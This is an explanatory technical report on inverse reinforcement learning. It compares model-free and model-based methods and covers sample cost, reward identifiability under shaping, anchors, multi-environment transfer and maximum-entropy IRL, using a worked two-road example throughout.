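# Model-free and model-based inverse reinforcement learning: sample cost, assumptions about dynamics, and recovering the right reward

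## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which is a number for each thing that might happen, and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. But for many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward down. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. Drivers balance speed against safety without being able to say how much of one they would give up for the other, but recordings of drivers merging are easy to get. An IRL method takes such recordings, called demonstrations, and returns a reward function that would explain them.

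Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application they know of is a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, which Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

To test a candidate reward, a method usually has to work out how an agent pursuing that reward would behave, which depends on how the world responds to the agent's actions. Some methods model those responses explicitly, while others rely on sampled experience. The choice affects how much data and computation a method needs, and may also affect whether the recovered reward is still useful once the world changes.

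### The decision process

Most IRL methods describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and the dynamics P(s'|s,a), the probability that the next state is s'. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with each reward discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay. The occupancy of a state-action pair is how often the policy visits it, either discounted in the same way or summed over an episode. The policy's expected return is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward.

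This report mainly uses two value functions. V(s) is the expected return from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest Q. Real demonstrators don't: two people in the same recorded situation often choose differently, and under strict optimality a single such choice could rule out the true reward. Many methods therefore assume a soft-optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), where the soft values satisfy

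Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over next states s'

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over actions a.

Rawat and Rust show that two different sets of assumptions lead to these equations. In the IRL version, the agent gets a bonus for the entropy (roughly, the randomness) of its policy. In the economists' version, the agent always takes its best action but has temporary preferences that the observer cannot see. Either way, the log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference between their Q values. The general formula divides Q by a scale factor σ, which sets how noisy the choices are and is 1 here.

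### Two roads to town

A traveller can take a safe road, which always leads to a town, or a short cut, which leads to the town with probability p = 0.5 and otherwise to a ditch. The trip ends in either place, with a reward of w for the town and 0 for the ditch. Neither road adds any reward or penalty of its own.

The road has Q = w and the short cut has Q = pw, so the soft-optimal log-odds of taking the road are w(1 − p). If the traveller takes the road on 80% of trips, the odds are four to one. With p = 0.5, this gives w = ln 4 / 0.5 = 2.77.

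Estimating w requires both the ln 4, which comes from the demonstrations, and the 0.5, which comes from the dynamics. The estimate also depends on the assumed noise. With σ = 2, the same trips would imply w = 5.55.

### The common loop

Larger problems have no such formula, so a method has to search. Arora and Doshi set out a template that many methods share, and Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give a similar one:

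1. Propose a reward.
2. Find how an agent would behave under it.
3. Compare that behavior with the demonstrations.
4. Update the reward, and go back to step 2 until the two roughly match.

In the two-road example, a first guess of w = 1 gives log-odds of 0.5, so the simulated traveller takes the road 62% of the time, which is too rarely, and w has to rise. A guess of w = 4 gives 88%, which is too often. The search settles at w = 2.77. Step 2 is the inner loop. It takes one multiplication here, but in realistic settings it is a full reinforcement learning problem that the method has to solve, or at least make progress on, every time the reward changes.

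The dynamics enter first in step 2, because the equation for Q contains P(s'|s,a). They can enter again in step 3, depending on what the method compares. If it compares only the choices made in each state, the policy is enough. If it compares how often the agent ends up in various places, it also needs the trajectory distribution, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write as a product:

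P(τ) = P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Each step contributes one factor from the policy and one from the dynamics to a trajectory's probability. The traveller has three possible trajectories: the road to town with probability 0.8, the short cut to town with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the short cut to the ditch with probability 0.1.

In his 1998 statement of the problem, which Osa and colleagues reproduce, Stuart Russell listed the agent's behavior, what it senses, and a model of the physical environment as inputs. In much of the later work, researchers try to do without the model.

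### With a model and without one

Model-based IRL uses an explicit model of the dynamics. The learner may be given this model, for example by being told that p = 0.5, or may estimate it from data, for example by counting how many recorded trips down the short cut ended in the ditch. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) likewise defines model-based reinforcement learning to include both known and learned models.

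The two cases carry different risks, though, because a learned model has errors and an optimizer tends to find them. Gammelli and colleagues explain that a planner steers toward places where the model predicts high performance, including those where the prediction is wrong.

Model-free IRL relies on sampled transitions or trajectories and never represents the dynamics, P. Although P appears in the equation for Q, one way to avoid needing it is to replace the sum over next states with the next state that actually occurred. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, does this by moving its estimate of Q(s,a) after each step a little toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Over many visits, next states occur in proportion to P, so the updates average over them correctly without an explicit model of P.

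Another method takes the logarithm of the product above, which turns it into a sum. The dynamics terms in that sum do not contain the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the derivative used to adjust the policy. The learner still needs trajectories generated by the real dynamics, but it does not need to know the transition probabilities.

Simulators make it harder to distinguish model-free from model-based methods. A black-box simulator takes a state and an action and returns only a next state. Rawat and Rust observe that most successful recent applications of reinforcement learning are model-based in the sense that they train in simulation, even where the learning algorithm is model-free. The more useful test is probably how the algorithm uses the simulator. A method is model-free if it only draws samples, which then count as interaction, and model-based if it plans with the simulator's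 transition probabilities or rules. By that test, learning the values of chess positions purely from self-play is model-free, while AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead using the rules, is model-based.

A model-free method that trains in a simulator therefore still needs an accurate model of the environment, but someone else has built it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that reward inference, including IRL, typically assumes access during training to the whole decision process except the reward.

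Papers do not use the labels "model-free" and "model-based" consistently. In one chapter, Osa and colleagues define model-based methods as those that learn a forward model, and in another as those that assume the dynamics are known. They also list guided cost learning, which works from sampled trajectories, under both labels. Economists often call a method model-based merely because the historical data could be used to estimate P. A label in an older paper is worth checking against the algorithm.

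Model-free and model-based methods barely differ in the two-road example, since the share of short-cut trips that arrive is an estimate of p in both. The difference matters more as problems grow. A full table of the dynamics has an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, while a table of Q values has one for every state and action. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the dynamics table has ten million entries and the Q table has ten thousand. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of model-free methods, because most transitions in real problems have probability zero and a compact formula may cover the rest.

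### Demonstrations, interaction and computation

"Sample cost" can refer to different things. Arora and Doshi define the sample complexity of IRL as the number of trajectories in the demonstration, but in reinforcement learning the same phrase usually refers to the steps the learner takes. A method may need few trajectories but many learner steps, or the reverse, so it's best to count trajectories, learner steps and computation separately.

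Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat expert demonstrations as the scarce resource, because a robotics lab can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every recording. Their method chooses the conditions for each new demonstration, and it learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

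Interaction is the learner's own experience, in the world or in a simulator. It is safe and easy to collect in a good simulator, but a physical robot exploring near people can do real damage. Osa and colleagues name the need to sample many trajectories as the main drawback of model-free IRL, and data efficiency as the main advantage of using a model.

According to Arora and Doshi, most of the time in each iteration goes to the inner loop, which solves the decision process. Rawat and Rust put one sweep of the simplest exact method at about |A||S|² operations for |A| actions and |S| states, and a grid with N points along each of d dimensions has N^d states. A robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million states, so a single sweep takes around 10¹² operations per action. A solution takes many sweeps, and the method needs a new solution whenever the reward changes. Sparse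 dynamics and function approximation (fitting a compact formula or neural network instead of a table) reduce the computation a great deal, but they don't remove the need for repeated solutions.

The traveller example shows why observed choices and trials of the short cut cannot replace each other. Suppose the learner sees 100 trips and the traveller takes the road on 80 of them. Even if p is known exactly, sampling error in that proportion gives w a standard error of about 0.5. Suppose instead that the 80% is exact but the learner has to estimate p by driving the short cut 100 times. The standard error of p is then 0.05, which gives w a standard error of about 0.28. The first error shrinks only if the learner watches more trips, and the second only if it drives the short cut more often, so faster computation reduces neither.

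### Copying behavior and recovering a reward that transfers

Someone who only wants to reproduce the traveller's behavior does not need w. Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy directly to the recorded states and actions, and in its basic form it needs neither a model of the dynamics nor any interaction with the environment. Here it would return "take the road 80% of the time." Its known weakness is that small errors lead the policy into states the expert never visited, where the demonstrations offer no guidance and, as Gammelli and colleagues describe, the mistakes compound. IRL can also be used to reproduce behavior, with the reward as a compact summary of it. Any reward will then do if it reproduces the demonstrations under the original dynamics.

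Transfer means using the recovered reward to choose behavior under different dynamics, which requires more than imitation. Suppose a road crew repairs the short cut so that p rises to 0.9. A traveller with w = 2.77 now has log-odds of 2.77 × 0.1 = 0.277 and takes the road 57% of the time. The cloned policy still takes it 80% of the time. The recovered reward predicts the new behavior correctly because the repair changed the dynamics, not what the traveller wants.

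Economists usually have this second aim. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and seldom changed the rate, so past data contain little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how those owners would behave under other taxes.

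The two aims need different measures. Arora and Doshi favor the inverse learning error, the gap in value under the true reward between the expert's policy and the policy that the learned reward produces. In its usual form, it compares both policies under the same dynamics. Villin and colleagues instead take a set of dynamics, find the policy that the learned reward produces for each, and score the learned reward by the largest shortfall in value under the true reward. A learned reward can do perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second, because several rewards usually fit the same behavior and may produce different policies once the dynamics change. The value of 2.77 carries over to the repaired short cut only if we assume that the traveller cares about nothing but arriving.

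## What behavior reveals about the reward

Suppose the traveller also has feelings about the short cut itself, perhaps because it is muddy. Let k be the penalty for driving it, which is negative if the traveller enjoys the drive. The log-odds of taking the road become w(1 − p) + k, so the observed 80% now implies only that w/2 + k = ln 4 = 1.39. That is one equation with two unknowns, and very different rewards satisfy it:

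| Reward for the town (w) | Penalty on the short cut (k) | Road share at p = 0.5 | Road share at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | −3.61 | 80% | 3% |

The three rewards fit the recorded trips equally well, but they lead to completely different predictions once repairs ensure that the short cut always reaches the destination. Observing more trips would not help distinguish them, because the calculation already treats the 80% as exact.

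### Degenerate rewards and the feasible set

This problem is as old as the field. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterizing all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They assumed a perfectly rational agent and a reward R that depends only on the state. If a₁ denotes whatever action the policy takes in each state, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

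(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state,

where P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of next-state probabilities under the two actions. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the agent keeps following the policy. The condition therefore requires a₁ to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that a leads to.

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal. If rewards may depend on actions, another uninformative solution is to give the agent a positive reward for the actions it was observed to take and zero for all others, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell dealt with the degenerate solutions by preferring rewards under which a single deviation from the policy greatly reduces the agent's expected return. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but the demonstrations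 provide no evidence for it.

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal for the given dynamics. The meaning of "optimal" depends on the assumed model of behavior. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) define separate feasible sets for strictly optimal experts, soft-optimal experts, and experts who choose noisily but value the future as if they would act perfectly from then on. All three sets are unbounded.

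Soft-optimality shrinks the set of rewards that fit the behavior. Under a constant reward, the traveller would now take each road half the time, so the observed 80% rules out a constant reward. The frequencies also indicate how much better one action is than another, which a strictly optimal agent's choices never do. But plenty of ambiguity remains, because the table above already assumes soft-optimality.

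### Potential shaping

The remaining ambiguity has an exact form. Take any function c(s) of the state and change the reward to

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')|s,a],

where the expectation is over next states under the given dynamics. This change is called potential shaping, and c is the potential. To see that a soft-optimal agent behaves the same under r' as under r, guess that the new action values are Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s) and check the two soft equations.

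1. Adding c(s) to every action value in a state adds c(s) to the log of the summed exponentials, so V'(s) = V(s) + c(s). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, calls this the shift identity.
2. Substituting V' into the equation for Q' gives r(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')|s,a] + γE[V(s')|s,a] + γE[c(s')|s,a].
3. The two expectations of c cancel. What remains is Q(s,a) + c(s), as guessed.

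All the action values in a state have moved by the same amount, so their differences, and therefore the policy, are unchanged.

Cao and colleagues prove that nothing else is in the feasible set of a soft-optimal expert. For any function v(s), exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a].

With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the reward has 10,000 entries, but the policy supplies only nine free numbers per state because the ten action probabilities must sum to one. That leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined, the value v(s) of each state. Cao and colleagues describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from preferences over future states, since Q adds the two together and behavior depends only on Q.

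The result depends on the form of the noise. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that the feasible set can be larger than this if a different regularizer replaces the entropy bonus, or if the expert obeys safety constraints. Some regularizers give poor actions a probability of exactly zero, so the observer can infer that an action the expert never takes is bad, but not how bad. With a constraint, the observer cannot tell whether the expert avoids something because its reward is low or because the constraint forbids it.

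### The log π reward

Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula removes the dynamics term and leaves r(s,a) = log π(a|s), so each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it in state s.

If r = log π and all future values are zero, the exponentials of the action values in each state are the action probabilities. These sum to one, and the logarithm of one is zero, so the future values are zero, as assumed, and the soft-optimal policy is π. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this fact as the starting point for a method of recovering rewards. The only requirement is that the policy has full support, meaning that it gives every action positive probability.

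Behavior cloning already yields a reward that fits the demonstrations as well as any reward can. Matching the expert's choices is therefore not evidence that a method has found what the expert wants, or even that the expert wants anything, because behavior cloning yields such a reward for any full-support policy, including one that picks actions uniformly at random.

For the traveller, the log π reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for taking the road, ln 0.2 = −1.61 for taking the short cut, and zero for arriving anywhere. The difference between the two routes is 1.39, as in the second row of the table, so this reward also predicts that the traveller will take the road 80% of the time after the repair, while the arrival reward predicts 50%.

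### When the ambiguity matters

If the dynamics stay fixed, shaping doesn't affect comparisons between policies. Along any trajectory, it adds c(s₀) − γE[c(s₁)] at the first step, γ(c(s₁) − γE[c(s₂)]) at the second, and so on. In expectation, each negative term cancels the positive term that follows it, so the sum is c(s₀). Every policy therefore gains the same amount from a given starting state. Always taking the road beats always taking the short cut by 2.77 − 1.39 = 1.39 under the arrival reward (to two decimals) and by −0.22 + 1.61 = 1.39 under the log π reward. The log π reward is therefore enough for ranking policies in the original environment.

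Under new dynamics the cancellation fails. The term γE[c(s')|s,a] in the recovered reward is an average over the old next-state probabilities, but the agent now moves according to new ones. This leaves each action with an extra term, γ times the new expectation of c(s') minus the old one, which acts like a real reward because it can differ between actions. The log π reward corresponds to c = −V, which is −2.77 for the town and 0 for the ditch. When p rises from 0.5 to 1, the expected potential after the short cut falls from −1.39 to −2.77. The traveller appears to dislike the short cut by 1.39 because the recovered reward still includes the old risk of the ditch.

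As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a potential-based shaping bonus, computed from the next state actually reached, leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the dynamics. When the transition probabilities change, the expected bonus changes with them. A reward stored as a table of r(s,a) loses this property because it has already averaged the bonus over next states using the old transition probabilities.

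How much of the ambiguity must be resolved depends on which environments the reward has to transfer to. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that exact transfer to every possible change in the dynamics, or even just to every small change, requires identifying the reward up to a constant. Transfer to one particular new environment can require resolving much less of the ambiguity.

### Fixing part of the reward in advance

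Economists have long removed the ambiguity by making an assumption, usually that they already know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Often they choose "do nothing" as the anchor and set its reward to zero. Kang associates the anchor assumption with a 2002 identification result by Magnac and Thesmar.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes the anchor to what it calls statewise affine normalizations. The analyst chooses weights μ(a|s) that sum to one in each state, together with a target g(s), and requires

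Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), summed over actions a.

Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor. Equal weights and a target of zero make the rewards in each state sum to zero. If a second dataset records how well things turned out on average in each state under the expert's own policy, those averages can serve as the target g(s), with weights μ = π.

Any such condition selects exactly one member of the feasible set. Substituting log π(a|s) + c(s) − γE[c(s')|s,a] for the reward and solving for c(s) gives

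c(s) = Σ μ(a|s) { g(s) − log π(a|s) + γE[c(s')|s,a] }.

This is the ordinary equation for the value of following the policy μ, with g − log π in place of the reward. For γ below 1 it has a single bounded solution. We can estimate log π without knowing the dynamics, but this equation contains an expectation over next states, so solving it requires either a model of the dynamics or sampled transitions.

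The weakness is that an analyst cannot use the demonstrations to test the normalization. All rewards in the feasible set predict the same behavior, so a wrong anchor fits as well as a right one. For example, an analyst who knows that the road carries no reward might also set the rewards for being in the town and in the ditch to zero, thinking this a harmless convention. The solution is then w = 0 and k = 1.39. The convention is harmless in the original environment, but the resulting prediction after the repair is 80%. The anchor has to be true in every state that matters, which requires the analyst to already know a lot about the reward they are trying to infer.

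Another restriction is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-road example this sets k = 0, and the 80% then determines w. Cao and colleagues show that, in general, such a reward is identified up to a constant if and only if every non-constant function of the next state has an expected value that depends on the action in at least one current state. Informally, the actions must lead to sufficiently different next states. If the short cut had always reached the town, both roads would have led to the same place and the trips would have revealed nothing about w. Adversarial IRL relies on a restriction of this kind.

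Unlike an anchor, the state-only assumption is partly testable. It imposes one equation for each state-action pair but leaves only one unknown per state, so most policies are consistent with no state-only reward. An analyst who observed such a policy would know that the assumption is wrong. The two-road example is too small for this check, since a suitable w exists for every road share.

A deadline can also supply the missing information. Someone with ten steps left weighs the future differently from someone with one step left, so a policy that changes as time runs out helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, the reward at the deadline is known, and the decision process meets two conditions. The agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps,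 and different sequences of actions must produce as many linearly independent patterns of state visits as there are states. In their three-state example, a horizon of seven steps is enough. However, the observer must see the policy at each distance from the deadline, which takes many complete trajectories.

### Demonstrations under several dynamics

The most direct remedy is to watch the same expert in a changed environment. Suppose the road crew first partly repairs the road, to p = 0.9, and the traveller then takes it on 57% of trips, a log-odds of 0.277. The observer now has two equations, 0.5w + k = 1.386 and 0.1w + k = 0.277. Subtracting them gives w = 2.77 and therefore k = 0, so the observer no longer needs to assume that the traveller is indifferent to mud.

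For larger problems, Cao and colleagues express the shared reward in terms of each environment's policy and unknown value function, then set the two expressions equal. This gives a linear system with one equation per state-action pair and two unknowns per state. They call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if, with the policy terms removed, every solution to the system has at least one constant value function. Such a pair identifies the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains more intuitively that identification is impossible if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

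Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The test stacks the matrices I − γPₐ for all actions a in each of two environments, then puts the two stacks side by side. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the combined matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The required rank is one less than 2|S| because behavior cannot reveal the constant. In all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35. Two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often moves went astray (40% and 20%) also passed.

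Two experts with different discount factors can be enough to identify the reward even if their environments have the same dynamics, because the more patient expert puts more weight on the same future. Rolland and colleagues show that the requirement is the same as for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert.

Environments commonly contain an exogenous variable, which evolves by itself, whatever the agent does and whatever else happens, as the weather does. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is then never identifiable, however many experts are observed. A traveller may love sunny days, but since no choice of road affects the sunshine, that preference never shows up in behavior. For the same reason, the failure is often harmless, as long as the weather is also outside the traveller's control in the new environment.

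Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to a given third environment. Any reward that fits the first two experts will work there if and only if watching a third expert in that environment would not narrow the feasible set. They tested the condition in a grid where wind pushes the agent, with 400 combinations of position and wind direction. The reward was never fully identifiable, but after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts gave no more information about the reward, and the recovered reward produced the right policy under new winds.

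Rolland and colleagues' second test used a standard economic model of a firm choosing how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The combined matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed. The transfer condition still held for an environment with productivity shocks of size 0.6, compared with the shocks of 0.02 and 0.04 that the two experts had faced. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), the firm's reward became exactly identifiable.

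All these conditions assume that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how this assumption can mislead, using an example with two states and two environments. The expert in each environment wants to be in the second state. Actions have no effect in the first environment, while in the second, one action in one state shifts the next-state probabilities by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but when β is small, both experts also look nearly optimal under the opposite reward, which penalizes being in the second state. With a finite number of demonstrations, a method could return that opposite reward, which would lead an agent to avoid the second state in a new environment where actions do matter.

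The two-road example has the same weakness. With 100 recorded trips at p = 0.5 and another 100 at p = 0.9, the standard error of w is about 0.8. If the second environment has p = 0.51 instead, the two equations still have full rank, but the standard error is about 35, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. The shaping changes available under given dynamics form a subspace of the space of rewards. The subspaces for two environments always share the constants, and the second principal angle between them, θ, measures how close they are to sharing anything else. If both experts are within a small ε̂ of optimal for the recovered reward, the loss from using that reward under any other dynamics is at most proportional to ε̂ / sin²(θ/2). The rank condition fails when θ is zero, and when θ is small, the loss can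 be large even if ε̂ is small.

They also prove that the reward recovered from a single expert transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the original ones. This makes the 2023 impossibility result less discouraging, because that result only rules out exact transfer to all nearby environments when the reward is unrestricted.

The constants in these bounds are large. For entropy-regularized experts, one factor is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is 4¹², or about 17 million. These are worst-case bounds, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far they can be tightened. Their experiments are better evidence that the angle matters in practice. They recovered a reward from two experts in a windy grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from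 each. Stronger winds made the two environments less alike and increased the angle. The recovered reward was then closer to the true one, and it transferred better both to a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions' effects switched around.

The rank test and the angle both require transition probabilities, so in this respect the remedy is model-based even if the method that fits the reward is not. When the probabilities are estimated, the rank also becomes unreliable, because tiny errors can give a rank-deficient matrix full rank. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another rank, to exceed a multiple of the estimation error.

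### Choosing the dynamics

If some pairs of environments are much more informative than others, it makes sense to choose them deliberately, as Villin and colleagues do. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the expert is soft-optimal, and that the noise scale is known. If the expert is not quite optimal for the assumed model, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

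The method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. Then, for each environment, it computes how sensitive its optimal policy is to each direction of change in the reward, and compares this with how precisely earlier demonstrations have determined the reward in that direction. It requests the next demonstration in the environment where the most remains to be learned about the reward.

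After the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. For dynamics outside the available set, the bound has a second term that further demonstrations cannot reduce. It covers parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behavior in any of the available ones. For example, if every available short cut had p = 0.5, no selection rule could separate w from k.

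Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss over 1,000 dynamics that the learner had never seen. In one kind of training set, the environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other the differences were uneven. The table shows the losses multiplied by 100:

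| How the demonstrations were collected and used | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavior cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

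In the evenly different set, almost all of the benefit comes from using several environments, and selecting them carefully adds little. Selection matters much more when a few environments are unusually informative. In the bottom two rows, where the demonstrations came from one environment, IRL transferred worse than copying the policy. The unidentified part of the reward seems to have hurt transfer, even though a reward is supposed to be a more portable description of a task than a policy.

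The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a set of 100 random mazes with 49 cells each, where the agent's reward depended on reaching one of three goals. Actively choosing mazes from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The active method often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the cells it can reach.

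The guarantees do not cover the version that performed best, which skips the first phase. The method also has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every environment each time it updates the reward. All the tests used small problems that allow exact calculation, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on a real robot.

### Settling for one representative

Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods into three groups for cases where there is only one environment to learn from and no credible anchor. The first group picks any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. The second chooses the policy whose worst loss over a bounded part of the feasible set is smallest, which is cautious and generally hard to compute. The third minimizes the average loss over the feasible set, which requires choosing a weight for each reward.

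Lazzati and Metelli favor minimizing the average loss, which is the same as planning with the average reward, or centroid, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. The average depends on how the rewards are weighted. They show that giving equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They instead limit the size of the value function and of the advantages (how far each action falls short of the state's value), which treats all the policies under consideration equally.

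For a soft-optimal expert who can reach every state, the centroid is log π, up to scale and a constant. This follows almost directly from Cao and colleagues' description of the feasible set. Each feasible reward is log π plus a shaping term built from v, and the weighting is symmetric between v and −v, so the shaping terms average to zero. For a strictly optimal expert, the centroid assigns reward 1 to the demonstrated action and 0 to the others in every state the expert visits. An observer can estimate either centroid from demonstrations alone, without knowing the dynamics or interacting with the environment.

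This partly justifies the log π reward as a compromise for someone who knows nothing else, but it does not make the reward any better at separating what the expert wants from how the old environment worked. The weighting is also neutral only for the environment in which the expert acted, and Lazzati and Metelli note that it may not be neutral under other dynamics. In their simulations, an expert on a 10-by-10 grid walked right for a few steps and then stopped. They then reversed the controls, so that the action for "right" moved the agent left. Planning with the centroid produced a policy aimed at repeating the expert's actions rather than reaching the place where the expert had stopped. That policy is correct if the expert cared about the movements themselves, but it sends the agent the wrong way if the expert was trying to get somewhere.

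## Calculating behavior from known dynamics

Early IRL methods usually took the dynamics as given. In the classical setup that Arora and Doshi describe, the learner has demonstrations and knows all the transition probabilities, but not the reward. From these probabilities it can calculate, without interacting with the environment, how an agent pursuing any candidate reward would behave.

Unlike IRL, behavior cloning developed with mostly model-free methods. Osa and colleagues explain that behavior cloning researchers often planned paths for robots whose built-in controllers already handled the physics, so the dynamics hardly mattered. An IRL method has to evaluate a new policy every time the reward changes, and a model of the dynamics makes that much easier.

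### Matching feature counts

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). The features φ are measurable properties of a situation, such as a car's speed, and θ is the vector of their unknown weights. A policy π has feature counts μ(π), the expected total of each feature along a trajectory, so its expected return is θ·μ(π). A learner whose feature counts equal the expert's therefore earns the same expected return, whatever θ is.

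The algorithm, as Osa and colleagues set it out, searches for such a match:

1. Compute the expert's feature counts from the demonstrations, and those of an arbitrary first policy.
2. Find the weights, of length at most one, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the optimal policy for those weights, and its feature counts.
4. Add that policy to the list and go back to step 2, until the margin is close to zero.

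In the two-road example, let the only feature be arriving in the town, which the traveller does on 90% of trips. Suppose the first policy always takes the short cut and arrives on 50% of trips. The traveller beats it by the widest margin when the weight is 1, and the optimal policy for that weight always takes the road and arrives on 100% of trips. With both policies available, a positive weight makes the road policy better than the traveller and a negative weight makes the short-cut policy better, so the widest margin is zero, at a weight of zero, and the algorithm stops. Using the road policy on 80% of trips and the short-cut policy on 20% reproduces the traveller's feature count exactly, but the last reward is zero everywhere and therefore uninformative.

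In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues objected that feature matching leaves the policy ambiguous as well as the reward, because many policies or mixtures of policies can have the same feature counts. They also criticized maximum margin planning, a 2006 method that looks for a reward under which the demonstrated path beats every alternative by a margin. If the demonstrator is imperfect, such a reward may not exist. For example, no reward weights w make an 80–20 split between two roads strictly better than always taking the better one.

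### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues chose among the matching distributions with the principle of maximum entropy. It selects the most random distribution that fits the data, because any other would include preferences that the data do not support. If every action has exactly one outcome, the result is

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where f(τ) is the total of each feature along the path τ, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

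The learner picks the θ that makes the demonstrated paths most likely. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), where f̃ is the expert's average feature counts, and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ D(s) φ(s), summed over states s.

D(s) is how often the model predicts the agent will visit s. The gradient is therefore the expert's feature counts minus the predicted ones. If drivers use highways more than the model predicts, the weight on highways goes up. With deterministic dynamics, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global one, so following the gradient leads to the best fit.

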